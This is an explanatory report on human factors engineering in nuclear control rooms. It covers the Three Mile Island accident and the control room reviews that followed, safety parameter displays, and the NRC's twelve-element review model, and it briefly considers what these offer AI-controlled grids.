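# Human factors lessons from the digital modernization of nuclear control rooms, and what they offer AI-controlled grids and pipelines

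## How a nuclear control room works and what digital technology changed

In the main control room of a nuclear power plant, a small crew monitors the reactor, the turbine and their supporting systems, and brings the plant to a safe state when something breaks. Most US control rooms were built with gauges, lamps and hand switches, one for each pump, valve or measurement. Utilities have been replacing that hardware with software and screens, one system at a time. Human factors engineering (HFE) means designing equipment, procedures, training and staffing around what people can reliably perceive, decide and do. Since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators led by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have asked plant owners for evidence that they apply HFE.

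Much of that evidence concerns the human-system interface: the alarms, displays, controls and procedures through which operators monitor and act on the plant. Such interfaces also matter wherever people are responsible for a process that a machine mostly runs, as with power grids and pipelines, especially if artificial intelligence (AI) comes to control them.

### The crew

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift for a single running reactor, and one of each when it is in cold shutdown or refueling. Operators, known in the industry as reactor operators, work the controls, and senior operators are also licensed to direct other licensed operators. While the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls at all times. With narrow exceptions,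 only licensed staff may work the controls. A license is valid only for the plant it names, and someone who has not been actively doing the job may not simply resume it.

In a typical crew, one reactor operator handles the reactor and its cooling circuit, and the other handles the "balance of plant", meaning the steam, turbine and generator side. One senior operator supervises them in the control room. The other, the shift supervisor, is responsible for the whole site. Auxiliary operators, who need no license, walk the buildings, turn valves by hand and read local gauges. The shift technical advisor provides engineering judgment when the procedures do not fit the situation. A 1985 NRC policy, described in the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), lets a plant give that role to a separate person or combine it with a senior operator's post.

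The staffing rule counts only licensed operators, so a control room can be understaffed even when every position is filled. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes such a case at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. On November 28, 1994, with the reactor at power, both reactor operators left the control room. For about four minutes, a senior operator and three unlicensed trainees filled every position, until the trainee on the balance-of-plant side realized that nobody was supervising him.

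An ordinary shift is uneventful. The incoming crew reads the logs and goes over the control boards with the outgoing crew. Operators then watch trends, answer alarms, test standby pumps on a schedule, make small changes in power and keep track of equipment that maintenance workers have taken out of service.

When the reactor trips, or shuts down suddenly, the automatic systems act first. The crew then checks that the control rods are in, the turbine has stopped and the emergency pumps are running if the plant needs them. The supervising senior operator reads the emergency procedure aloud, and the reactor operators carry out each step and report back. The technical advisor follows a short list of safety functions, such as whether heat is leaving the core, to catch a mistaken diagnosis. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, a 2012 guide for the agency's reviewers, divides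 the work of supervising a plant into monitoring, detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. A crew can fail at any of these, and its performance depends heavily on situation awareness and workload. Situation awareness is how closely the operators' picture of the plant, and of where it is heading, matches its real condition. Workload is the mental, physical and time demands that a task places on them.

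An important human action is an operator action that the safety analysis or risk assessment relies on. Analysts compare the time available, or how long the plant can go without the action, with the time required for a crew to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. If a tank will run dry in thirty minutes and crews take twelve to switch the pumps to another source, the margin is eighteen minutes. A new display that makes the right valve harder to find shrinks that margin, even though the tank and pumps haven't changed.

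A plant's concept of operations describes who and what runs the plant, from where, and with how many people, in normal and abnormal conditions. The crew sizes in US law are based on the concept of operations for a large water-cooled reactor. The NRC concedes that they could be too large or too small for other designs.

### From sensor to display

In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, transmitters on the cooling circuit's piping convert the pressure into an electrical signal that travels along several paths. One path leads to the control system, which continuously holds the pressure near its target by working heaters and sprays. Another leads to the protection system, a safety system that acts only when the pressure crosses a limit, automatically shutting the reactor down and starting emergency cooling. A third leads to the gauges, recorders and alarms in the control room.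 Engineers put isolating devices between the paths so that a short circuit in a gauge cannot block a shutdown.

Designers use redundant channels so that a shutdown does not depend on one transmitter. A common arrangement has four channels, each with its own transmitter, power supply and electronics. Each channel compares its reading with the limit and votes to trip the reactor if the reading passes it. Any two votes out of four trip the reactor. In many plants, a trip cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods. The rods then drop into the core under their own weight, so a loss of power also shuts the reactor down.

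A protection system can fail by missing a real emergency or by tripping a healthy plant, and the two-out-of-four voting rule balances these risks. Suppose that each channel has a probability p of one in a hundred of being dead when the plant needs it, and that the channels fail independently. The system misses the emergency only if three or four channels are dead, which has a probability of 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about four in a million. If each channel also has one chance in a hundred of voting falsely, two or more false votes coincide about six times in ten thousand, whereas a one-out-of-four rule would trip the plant needlessly about four times in a hundred. A technician can also take one channel out for testing while the other three work as a two-out-of-three system.

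This arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault, such as a software error, that disables several redundant channels at once. If just one channel failure in a hundred were of that kind and took out all four, the system would miss an emergency about once in ten thousand demands. That is about twenty-five times the earlier figure, and adding channels of the same make would barely improve it. Analog channels can share faults too, for instance when the same technician miscalibrates all of them, but four processors running one program share every mistake in it. This is the standing objection to digital instrumentation and control, the software-based sensors, logic and actuating systems that replace analog circuits and relays. On the other hand, digital channels drift less than analog ones and can test themselves continuously.

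### Panels and workstations

Older control rooms have their boards in a U shape. *The Strategic Value of Human Factors Engineering in Control Room Modernization* (Hugo, Kovesdi and Joe, 2018) counts thousands of separate controls, instruments, indicators and alarm windows on them. The design is bad in some respects. An operator has to combine scattered readings in his or her head, and Hugo and colleagues think crews can overcome the complexity only through familiarity and intense training. But the boards also have an advantage that is easy to lose, which is that everything is in view at once and always in the same place. An operator can step back and see that a whole region of the boards has lit up, and a supervisor across the room can see whose hand is on which switch.

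A workstation shows a few pages out of what may be hundreds. Designers can put related values on one page, plot a trend next to its limit, or draw the pipework with live readings on it, none of which a fixed gauge allows. But the operator has to find the right page. The NRC calls this kind of work a secondary task, because the effort goes into the interface and not the plant, and warns that complicated secondary tasks often make people worse at their primary ones. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already set out the rule that operators should not have to switch between displays to gather the information for one decision, or to learn of trouble in a part of the process they are not thinking about. Many digital control rooms therefore keep a large overview display that everyone can see, which restores some of what the wall of gauges provided.

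Controls changed in the same way. A hand switch operates one component and has a fixed position and often a distinctive shape. A soft control is an image on a screen. The operator selects a pump or valve on a diagram, presses a button or types a value in the small window that opens, and confirms it. The same few square inches can control hundreds of components, so operators can make new errors, such as selecting the wrong component or misplacing a decimal point. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026), by two psychologists on the NRC's research staff, lists several error paths in digital environments, including actions on the wrong reactor unit, cues missed on crowded displays, and mode confusion, in which an operator misjudges which mode the automation is in.

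Procedures were digitized last. A paper emergency procedure comes in a binder. The reader keeps the place by hand, looks up each value on the control boards and turns to another binder when the procedure branches. A computerized procedure shows the steps on a screen and may also display live plant data, evaluate steps or carry them out. Software that only displays the text saves the crew some page-turning, while software that carries out the steps takes over part of the crew's job.

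Hugo and colleagues write that conventional power plants and the process industry have seen benefits from digital technology in operator performance, cost and maintainability. The claim is general, and their employer, Idaho National Laboratory, develops modernization methods with utilities, so it is weaker evidence than a trial with real crews would be. Whether a digital room is better than a conventional one depends on the design of both, not just the hardware, since a well-organized set of screens may work better than a poorly designed wall of panels but worse than a good one.

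### Why plants change over

Most owners began modernizing because of trouble with parts, not because they wanted better displays. Analog control equipment is expensive to maintain and, as Hugo and colleagues point out, even more expensive to replace once nobody makes the components. Plants are also staying open longer than their original licenses provided for, and longer than 1970s relay cabinets were meant to last. The oldest US commercial plants turned forty in 2009, most of the fleet is licensed for sixty years, and the Department of Energy has a research program aimed at running plants beyond that. In the year to May 2026, the NRC granted 18 license renewals covering roughly 17 gigawatts, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

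Most owners modernize a control room in steps because they won't close a running plant to rebuild it all at once. The usual result is a hybrid control room, in which operators use old analog panels and new digital interfaces side by side. Hall, Joe and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory*, describe the US fleet this way and say that each upgraded system has to stay consistent with the functions and behavior of the one it replaces. They also doubt that studies in all-digital research simulators, such as the one at Halden in Norway, can fully answer questions about American hybrid rooms.

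Designers of new reactors have no old control boards to preserve. Morrow and Hughes Green expect operators of small modular reactors and microreactors to supervise highly automated systems through digital interfaces and do little by hand during routine operation. These operators will also lack the vibration and sound cues that earlier operators had, and will rely entirely on the displays for information about the plant.

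### The operator as supervisor

Function allocation is the decision whether people, automation, passive physics or a combination performs a function. Emergency cooling, for example, can come from a pump that an operator starts, a pump that software starts, or a tank placed high enough for water to flow by gravity. Every digital upgrade reopens some of these decisions, and upgrades have tended to give more functions to automation and leave people to watch it and step in when needed.

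Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problems with that arrangement in a five-page paper. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators must also take over when the automation fails, which is when the plant behaves strangely and running it takes more than average skill. But manual skill and the knowledge needed for diagnosis both decay without use. Operators who ran a process by hand used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for it, and someone called in suddenly lacks that understanding. Monitoring the process does not provide it either, because laboratory studies of vigilance found that even motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens.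 Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them if its owners installed it because it decides faster and on more data than they do. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may need the greatest investment in training the human.

Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's studies, many of them about pilots, and she does not claim that automation always makes things worse. In one experiment she cites, manual control was better for a single control loop, while the autopilot was better in a busy cockpit simulator. Her argument applies to the minutes and hours after a reactor accident begins, when the crew must work out what the automatic systems have done and what they have missed. It does not apply to the first seconds. For failures that fast, with a pressurized-water reactor as the example, Bainbridge wanted a reliable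 automatic response whatever it cost, and no plant at all if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The argument has held up well for the later period. Morrow and Hughes Green still list fading skills, and long quiet stretches that end in a sudden spike of mental load. They report that pattern from today's plants and predict that it will be stronger in advanced reactors.

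*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a different complaint, applying Bainbridge's reasoning to the discipline itself. It argues that human factors practice treats the variability of human performance as a liability to control through training, procedures, design and automation, even though none of these would work without people who adapt. People have to adapt, for example, when they follow a written procedure in a situation its author did not foresee.

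In nearly all of this literature, the automation changes only when an engineer changes it. A retrained controller is a control or advisory system whose learned model is updated after it enters service. Its operators would have to keep updating their understanding of what it does, in addition to everything on Bainbridge's list.

### Regulators, rules and guidance

Each country licenses its own plants. The regulator is the NRC in the United States, the nuclear safety authority ASNR in France, the Office for Nuclear Regulation in Britain, STUK in Finland and the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission in South Korea. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards that national regulators draw on, but it does not license plants.

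The binding US text on control room design is brief. It requires a design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factors principles" but doesn't define them. The detail is mainly in three guidance documents that NRC staff use to judge compliance, as the NRC's *Human Factors* page explains. These are a chapter of the Standard Review Plan, the program review model (NUREG-0711) and a catalog of interface guidelines (NUREG-0700). None of them is legally binding, since the NRC notes at the front of NUREG-0711 that only statutes, regulations, licenses and orders are. An applicant may therefore meet the rule some other way, but has to persuade reviewers who work from the guidance. Hugo and colleagues call following the two NUREGs best practice.

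Integrated system validation is a set of performance tests in which representative crews run scenarios on a high-fidelity simulator of the complete design. A human engineering discrepancy is a recorded mismatch between the interface and a task need, design guideline or performance criterion.

The binding regulations are also changing. According to POWER, an executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC eighteen months to rewrite its regulations, and in March 2026 the agency finalized Part 53, a new licensing framework for reactors of any type. Applicants under Part 53 may propose their own minimum crew size, but the eCFR requires them to support it with human factors analysis if the plant depends on operators to bring an accident under control.

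## What the Three Mile Island accident changed

The US rule on control room design comes from requirements that the NRC drew up after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, the plant's second reactor lost much of its cooling water, and part of the core melted. *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), written by the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter had appointed, found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency water injection running. They cut it back because of what they saw on the control boards and what they had learned in training.

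### Two hours of misleading instruments

At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, and the reactor did the same within seconds. Pressure in the cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours.

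The plant's owner had installed an indicator light for this valve after it stuck open in an incident a year earlier. But the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed, and the crew thought it was shut. They could have stopped the leak at any time by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line. The temperature in the pipe downstream was a clue, but it had been well above its 130°F limit for weeks, so a high reading did not stand out. The plant's procedures called for closing the block valve above that limit, but nobody had done so.

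The misleading water level reading did more harm than the indicator light. The relief valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds the circuit's only pocket of steam. Operators could not measure the water in the reactor directly, so they inferred it from the level in this tank, which works as long as the rest of the circuit is full of liquid. With the valve stuck open, water surged up toward the opening, while steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and pushed more water into the tank, so the level rose even as the reactor lost water.

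The emergency pumps came on automatically about two minutes into the accident. The crew were used to keeping the water level within its specified range. When they saw a high level, they feared the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water, which would have left no steam cushion to control the pressure. According to the Kemeny Commission, they cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

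The pressure was falling, but an operator could interpret that only by also considering the temperature. Water boils at about 650°F at 2,200 pounds per square inch (psi), which is close to the reactor's normal pressure, and at about 545°F at 1,000 psi. Coolant at 580°F is therefore liquid at the higher pressure and boiling at the lower one, though the temperature gauge reads the same. The boards displayed pressure and temperature, but, as the Kemeny Commission pointed out, nothing on them directly indicated that the combination meant steam. An operator would have had to read both gauges and look up the boiling point in a table.

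More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident, distracting the operators, who had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. One shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Several instruments went off scale, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Operators also testified that a maintenance tag hung over one of the lights for the emergency feedwater valves, which were closed when they should have been open.

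### Who or what was to blame

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the operators' actions were the major factor in turning a minor incident into a serious accident. It traced those actions to deficient training, confusing procedures, a poor control room and organizations that did not learn from earlier incidents. Other investigators had instead concluded that the fundamental cause was operator error.

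The clearest warning had come from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. The same kind of valve stuck open there, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the injection. There were no serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and the crew closed the block valve after about twenty minutes. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memorandum urging the company to send operators clear instructions, but no instructions followed. The commission thought that, given all these deficiencies, an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable".

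The commissioners thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation, though seriously deficient in an accident. Only some favored complete modernization, but all agreed that a few fairly inexpensive improvements would have made the accident much easier to manage.

The NRC set up its own Special Inquiry Group under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, and hired the Essex Corporation to examine the human factors side. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) describes a full-scale replica of the consoles, which the team built from 280 photographs mounted on foam board. The crew who had been on duty then directed a walkthrough of their actions during the first 150 minutes. The Essex team also scored the panels using methods developed for testing military systems. Of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels, 503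 were out of sight for an operator of fifth-percentile height standing at the front panels. On the three sub-panels for the cooling circuit, the pressurizer and the steam side, the displays failed 91 percent of the applicable criteria and the labels failed 68 percent. The operators themselves had made 800 changes to the labels.

The utility's training program fully complied with government standards but spent only 5 percent of its time on simulators, where operators can practice diagnosing problems. Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors came from the equipment, the presentation of information, the procedures and the training, not from deficiencies in the operators. They said they fully agreed with the Kemeny Commission, but their claim is stronger. Their scores show that the panels broke most of the rules, but don't show how the same crew would have done in a better control room.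 The sequence of events is better evidence that the design mattered, because each of the crew's worst decisions matches a specific misleading reading. The technology of the period doesn't explain the panels' flaws, since the Essex team found operators and equipment better matched at Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, where designers had planned the panels around the operator.

The Rogovin group also wanted more human factors engineering, with better displays and control room design, according to *Experience in the review of utility control room design review* (1984). That paper traces the later remedies to these two inquiries and to a third effort inside the NRC, which began in May 1979 and produced the *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report*.

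### Reviewing every control room

The NRC published an action plan in May 1980 as NUREG-0660 and clarified its requirements that November in NUREG-0737. In December 1982 it condensed the parts about emergency response into Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737, in which it asked each owner to carry out a detailed control room design review, install a safety parameter display system and upgrade the emergency procedures. Supplement 1 was general guidance, which the NRC made binding plant by plant through orders and license conditions. The agency let owners negotiate their schedules because some could not meet the original dates.

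*Nuclear power plant control room design modifications* (1987) explains that a design review was meant to find changes that would significantly reduce risk. The review team typically included operators, engineers and human factors specialists. They worked out what the crew would have to do in an emergency and what information and controls each task needed, then compared that list with what was on the control boards. They also checked the boards against guidelines on matters such as legibility, labeling and reach, and asked operators what had given them trouble. The team recorded each mismatch as a human engineering discrepancy, judged how much it mattered to safety, chose a correction, and checked that it did not cause a new problem.

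The relief valve shows why the team needed to look at tasks as well as hardware. Operators need to confirm that the valve has closed, but the indicator light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position. A survey of lettering and lamp colors could have missed this problem, which a comparison with the operator's task would have revealed.

GPU Service Corporation's *A Review of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 Control Room* (1980) is an early example of such a review. It recommends improvements to the control room of the undamaged reactor beside the one in the accident, and the owner relied on it in testimony answering objections to the control room's design.

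Control rooms at other operating plants also had many design problems that could degrade operators' performance, according to a review reported by EPRI, the utilities' research institute. Typical problems included ambiguous labels, related gauges placed far apart, identical-looking controls side by side, and alarm windows in no order of priority. Owners could correct many of these with paint, tape and new labels, for instance by drawing a line around one system's controls or marking a gauge's normal range in color. Moving an instrument was much harder because it meant cutting into a panel and rerouting wires that the plant needed to run.

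According to the NRC, every US commercial plant, whether running or under construction, had to undergo a control room design review, and the agency's guideline catalog, NUREG-0700, became the de facto design standard as a result. By the end of fiscal 1986, the NRC had issued its evaluations of the reviews for all but about 25 plants.

The safety benefit is hard to quantify. When NRC staff estimated the value of a formal control room standard for future plants, they assumed it would cut the relevant operator errors by 3 percent, a figure they acknowledged was very uncertain. Under that assumption, the expected frequency of core melt at a pressurized-water reactor fell from 3.1 to 3.01 per 100,000 reactor-years.

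### New procedures and a new screen

Before the accident, emergency procedures typically dealt with one event each, such as a pipe break or a loss of feedwater. The crew had to identify the event to choose the right procedure, and at Three Mile Island they didn't know they had a leak. The symptom-based procedures introduced afterward start from what the crew can observe. If the coolant gets too close to its boiling point, for example, they keep injecting water, whatever the cause. *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues, 1989) calls the new procedures "function-oriented", because the crew monitors and maintains a few critical safety functions throughout the emergency.

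The safety parameter display system gathers the readings for five safety functions in one place, usually on a computer screen: control of the nuclear reaction, core cooling, the integrity of the cooling circuit, radioactivity, and conditions in the containment building. For pressurized-water reactors, the NRC's sample list of readings includes the subcooling margin, which is how far the coolant is below its boiling point. Operators no longer have to work this out from two gauges and a table.

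The NRC wanted these displays quickly, so it let owners install them without prior approval and did not require the displays to meet the standards for safety equipment. It also told owners to train crews to respond to accidents with and without the displays, because it worried that operators would come to depend on them.

The first results came in 1985, when NRC staff visited six operating reactors and found three of the displays highly unreliable and inaccurate, up to two years after the owners had declared them operational. NUREG-1342, a larger survey by Lapinsky and colleagues, covered 57 reactor units.

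| Requirement | Units that met it, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Designed to work in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions | 57 |
| Convenient location | 40 |
| Concise display | 37 |
| Enough readings to monitor all five safety functions | 25 |
| Continuous display of safety status | 21 |
| Adequate procedures and training | 21 |
| Adequate reliability | 12 |
| Full use of human factors principles | 12 |

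The staff also estimated that about 75 percent of all plants still lacked a fully operational system, more than five years after the NRC had asked for prompt installation. (The count of units with enough readings is slightly incomplete, since the staff called 25 sufficient and 29 inadequate.)

Some of the faults resembled those of 1979. Most of the systems had at least a few errors in their on-off signals, which could make an open valve appear shut. One plant's screen hung from the ceiling, too high to read. Some programmers had forgotten that coolant normally goes to the pump seals, so their leak alarm was always lit. At another plant, a main user of the display thought one color meant too few valid readings, when it meant that a critical safety function was in jeopardy.

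Other faults were new and came from the software. Some systems averaged several sensors without checking for a broken one. Suppose three transmitters measure pressure, and operators should become concerned when it falls to 1,900 psi. If one transmitter has failed and reads 3,000, the average reaches 1,900 only when the true pressure has dropped to 1,350. On some systems, anyone at a connected terminal could replace a live reading with a typed-in number, with no indication on the screen. In a few cases the terminal was in a corporate office miles away. About 30 percent of the systems froze frequently. Several plants told their operators not to use the display, and where the NRC staff found false information on a display, they told the owner to switch that display off.

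The table shows how many units met the requirements, and a unit could fail for omitting a few variables. The staff audited the screens and interviewed users, but they did not measure whether crews handled accidents better with the display. The reliability result is the hardest to discount, because operators who distrust a screen stop looking at it. Where the system was reliable, operators generally used it every day and trusted it at least as much as the other instruments.

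### Why regulators turned to the design process

The owners who met the human factors requirement did much of the work before they had a product to inspect. They identified what users needed at the start, set acceptance criteria, involved operators in the design and had trained crews try the system in simulated emergencies. Where owners had not checked the design as they went along, Lapinsky and colleagues usually found hardware that a single failure could disable, significant software errors and operators who did not accept the system. This is a correlation, and a well-run utility might have produced a good display under any review. But some of the faults were hard to remove afterwards. In a few systems, the program was on computer chips, so taking one failed sensor off the display required new chips. Replacing them could take months, during which operators saw bad data.

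Working with finished plants also limited what the NRC could ask for. To avoid delays, the staff did not require any reading that needed a new sensor, so the new screens could only reorganize what the plants already measured.

Lapinsky and colleagues wrote that testing alone could not assure reliable information across the full range of emergencies, and that a one-time test could not show whether a system would stay sound if people could modify it without control or documentation. So they wanted owners to build reliability in during design and protect it afterwards through software maintenance and quality assurance. The NRC later extended this approach to the whole control room, in a review program that now has twelve elements and begins long before the room is built.

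## How regulators review human factors, element by element

The NRC published the first version of NUREG-0711 in 1994 to review new reactor designs. The control rooms had not been built, so NRC staff examined how the companies were designing them. The current version, Revision 3 of 2012, also covers changes to existing plants, although reviewers use only some of its twelve elements for a small change.

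For most elements, the applicant (the company asking for approval) can submit either finished results or a plan. A plan must describe the method step by step, in enough detail that different engineers following it would get consistent results. The NRC prefers to see plans early because its staff can then object while the design is still easy to change. But if the NRC certifies a design based on a plan, its safety finding depends partly on work not yet done. It therefore requires inspections, tests and acceptance criteria to make sure the applicant completes the work as planned.

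### From plant goals to screens

The NRC calls its method "top-down". It starts with the plant's goals of protecting the public and generating power. Designers divide the safety goal into functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the reactor, then identify the processes, systems and components that can carry out each function. One branch of the NRC's diagram runs from safety through heat removal to a single relief valve.

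Designers then decide which functions people will perform, wholly or in part. They break those functions into tasks, group the tasks into jobs, and check that no job is too much for the person doing it. They base the alarms, displays, controls, procedures and training on what the tasks require. A reviewer can therefore ask which task needs a particular gauge, or which gauge serves a particular task.

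The weakness of this method is that an early omission carries through to the later steps. If designers never realize that someone may have to start a pump by hand, they won't analyze the task, design a display for it or write a test scenario. The review of operating experience partly guards against this because it starts with what has gone wrong at real plants.

The table shows the main connections between the elements. The NRC expects designers to repeat the analyses as the design develops, so the order is not strict.

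| Element | What goes in | What comes out | Where it goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Program management | Goals, assumptions, constraints | Team, plan, issue-tracking system | All other elements |
| 2. Operating experience review | Records of earlier plants, interviews with operators | Known problems and good features | Elements 3 to 10 |
| 3. Function analysis and allocation | Plant goals, operating experience | Roles of people and automation | Task analysis |
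| 4. Task analysis | Functions that people perform | Information, controls, time and people for each task | Elements 5 to 10 |
| 5. Staffing and qualifications | Tasks, regulations | Number of people and their qualifications | Training, validation |
| 6. Important human actions | Risk assessment, safety analyses | List of actions that need most attention | Back to task analysis, then elements 7 to 10 |
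| 7. Interface design | Task requirements, design guidelines | Alarms, displays, controls | Procedures, training, validation |
| 8. Procedure development | Task requirements, interface | Operating and emergency procedures | Training, validation |
| 9. Training development | Knowledge and skills for each task | Training program | Validation, operation |
| 10. Verification and validation | Complete design, trained crews | Discrepancies and corrections | Design implementation |
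| 11. Design implementation | Validated design | Confirmation that the built plant matches it | Monitoring |
| 12. Human performance monitoring | Validation results, operating records | Evidence that the conclusions still hold | Later changes to the plant |

### One pump, twelve elements

Suppose the main feedwater pumps stop at a pressurized-water reactor. The steam generators need water to carry heat away from the reactor, so a backup pump should start automatically. If it doesn't, an operator has to start it by hand. The plant and all the numbers in this example are invented.

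**Program management.** The applicant sets up a human factors team and a system for tracking problems. If an early mock-up has the pump's switch next to an identical one for another pump, the problem stays in the tracking system until the risk of error is acceptably low. The record of the solution must be clear enough for an outsider to follow. The NRC also wants the team to have the authority to delay a product's installation until someone resolves the problem.

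**Operating experience review.** The team studies earlier plants, plants that already use the same technology, and incidents across the industry. It also interviews operators about accidents, failed screens and faulty automation. At Three Mile Island, feedwater pumps ran while their valves were closed, so the team records that a "pump running" light does not prove that water is flowing.

**Function analysis and allocation.** The NRC describes a range of automation from manual control to fully automatic, including automation that acts only with the operator's consent. Automation is suited to very fast, repetitive or precise work, and people to work that needs judgment. In this example, automation starts the pump, and the operator monitors it and acts as the backup. The NRC expects the applicant to count this monitoring in the operator's workload, and to consider all of a person's duties together,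 because duties that are reasonable separately may interfere with one another.

The applicant also lists the signs that a function is needed, available, working and achieving its purpose. For the backup feedwater, a falling water level in the steam generators shows that the system is needed, flow in the pipe shows that it is working, and a recovering level shows that it is achieving its purpose.

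**Task analysis.** Analysts break the action into steps and estimate how long each takes. Suppose the crew needs one minute to acknowledge the alarm, five to reach the right step in the procedure, two to realize that the automatic start has failed, one to start the pump, and two to check the valve and confirm the flow. The time required is eleven minutes. If an analysis of the plant shows that the water must be flowing within twenty-five minutes, the margin is fourteen minutes.

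The time estimates may come from interviews, mock-ups, computer models or expert panels, and the NRC asks applicants to limit bias and assess the uncertainty. In this example, if every step took 50% longer, the crew would need sixteen and a half minutes and still have time to spare. The analysts may rely only on equipment that would work in the emergency. If the power failure that stopped the main pumps also turned off the flow display, the crew would need another way to confirm the flow.

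**Staffing and qualifications.** One reactor operator can start the pump from the control room while the senior operator reads the procedure. If someone also had to open a valve in the pump room, that would add twelve minutes and reduce the margin to two. If the steps then took 50% longer, the crew would be more than nine minutes late. The applicant would have to show that an auxiliary operator is always available in time, or return to function allocation and put a motor on the valve.

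**Important human actions.** The applicant uses both risk assessment and engineering analysis to identify the actions that matter most. Suppose crews fail to start a pump one time in a hundred, and the plant's estimated risk of core damage is 2 per 100,000 reactor-years. If crews always failed, the risk would be 8 per 100,000, or four times as high. Risk analysts call this ratio the action's "risk achievement worth". Crew failures account for only about 3 percent of the current risk, so an analyst who looked only at that share would overlook how much the plant depends on the operators.

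In earlier versions of NUREG-0711, this element covered only actions from the risk assessment. The current version, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, 2012), added actions that the engineers' safety analysis relies on and renamed the element.

**Interface design.** Designers turn the list of needs into alarms, displays and controls. For the pump, they might show the switch, valve position, flow and steam generator level on one page, with flow measured by a meter in the pipe rather than inferred from the start command. They also have to plan for partial failure of the screens or instruments.

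**Procedure development.** The emergency procedure has to match the equipment and the task. An instruction to "start the backup pump" would not reveal closed valves, so the writers add a step to check the flow and an instruction for what to do if there is none.

**Training development.** The task analysis identifies what an operator has to know, such as how to tell that an automatic start has failed. Instructors turn this into lessons and simulator practice. NRC staff review procedures and training under a separate chapter of the Standard Review Plan.

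**Verification and validation.** The applicant compares the interface with the task analysis and with design guidelines, as in the reviews that followed Three Mile Island, and then carries out the integrated system validation. A missing flow reading would fail the comparison with the task analysis, and a reading with tiny digits would fail the one with the guidelines. If the reading is legible but crews don't open the right page in time, the fault may appear only during validation in the simulator. The applicant then has to resolve the important discrepancies.

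**Design implementation.** The applicant checks that the plant as built matches the design that passed. An installer might have swapped two switches or put the flow meter in the wrong section of pipe. At an existing plant, the changeover is also a risk, because operators can face demands during a half-finished upgrade that they wouldn't face in either the old control room or the new one.

**Human performance monitoring.** The applicant has to show that the validation's conclusions remain true over the years. For instance, trainers could time the pump task in regular simulator sessions. If the usual time rose from eleven minutes to sixteen after a software change, they would investigate. The plant may do this through its existing training and problem-reporting programs.

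The number of errors the whole program prevents is harder to estimate. O'Hara and colleagues based Revision 3 mainly on comments from the people who conduct the reviews and on NRC technical documents. Those sources can show whether the guide is clear and up to date, but measuring its effect would require comparing operator errors at reviewed and unreviewed plants.

### Guidelines for the screens

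NUREG-0711 covers how applicants should organize the work, and NUREG-0700 contains the detailed rules for the interface. Reviewers use these rules to check a finished interface or the applicant's own style guide. The fifteen sections of NUREG-0700 range from basic displays and analog controls to alarms, soft controls, computerized procedures, automation and workstations.

Revision 4 of *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) came out in January 2026. It lists minor updates to the sections on information displays, user interaction, large panels, soft controls and communication. The main addition is a section on how separate parts of the interface work together to support a crew, including displays that the whole group can see. In the pump example, a reviewer could use it to check whether the supervisor can follow what the operator is doing on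 a workstation. The listed updates do not cover the sections on automation or computerized procedures, although the revision makes the whole document easier to read.

Other countries cover the same subjects with a different balance between rules and judgment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards that designers can follow directly, and the NRC refers its reviewers to two of them: IEC 60964, on control room design, and IEC 61839, on analyzing functions and assigning them to people or machines. In Britain, inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation use safety assessment principles that also cover task analysis, staffing, procedures and the division of work between people and equipment. The principles leave the choice of method to the plant's owner, who has to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This gives an owner with an unusual design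 more freedom, but it gives the inspector fewer fixed criteria for judging the design.

### Fitting the review to the plant

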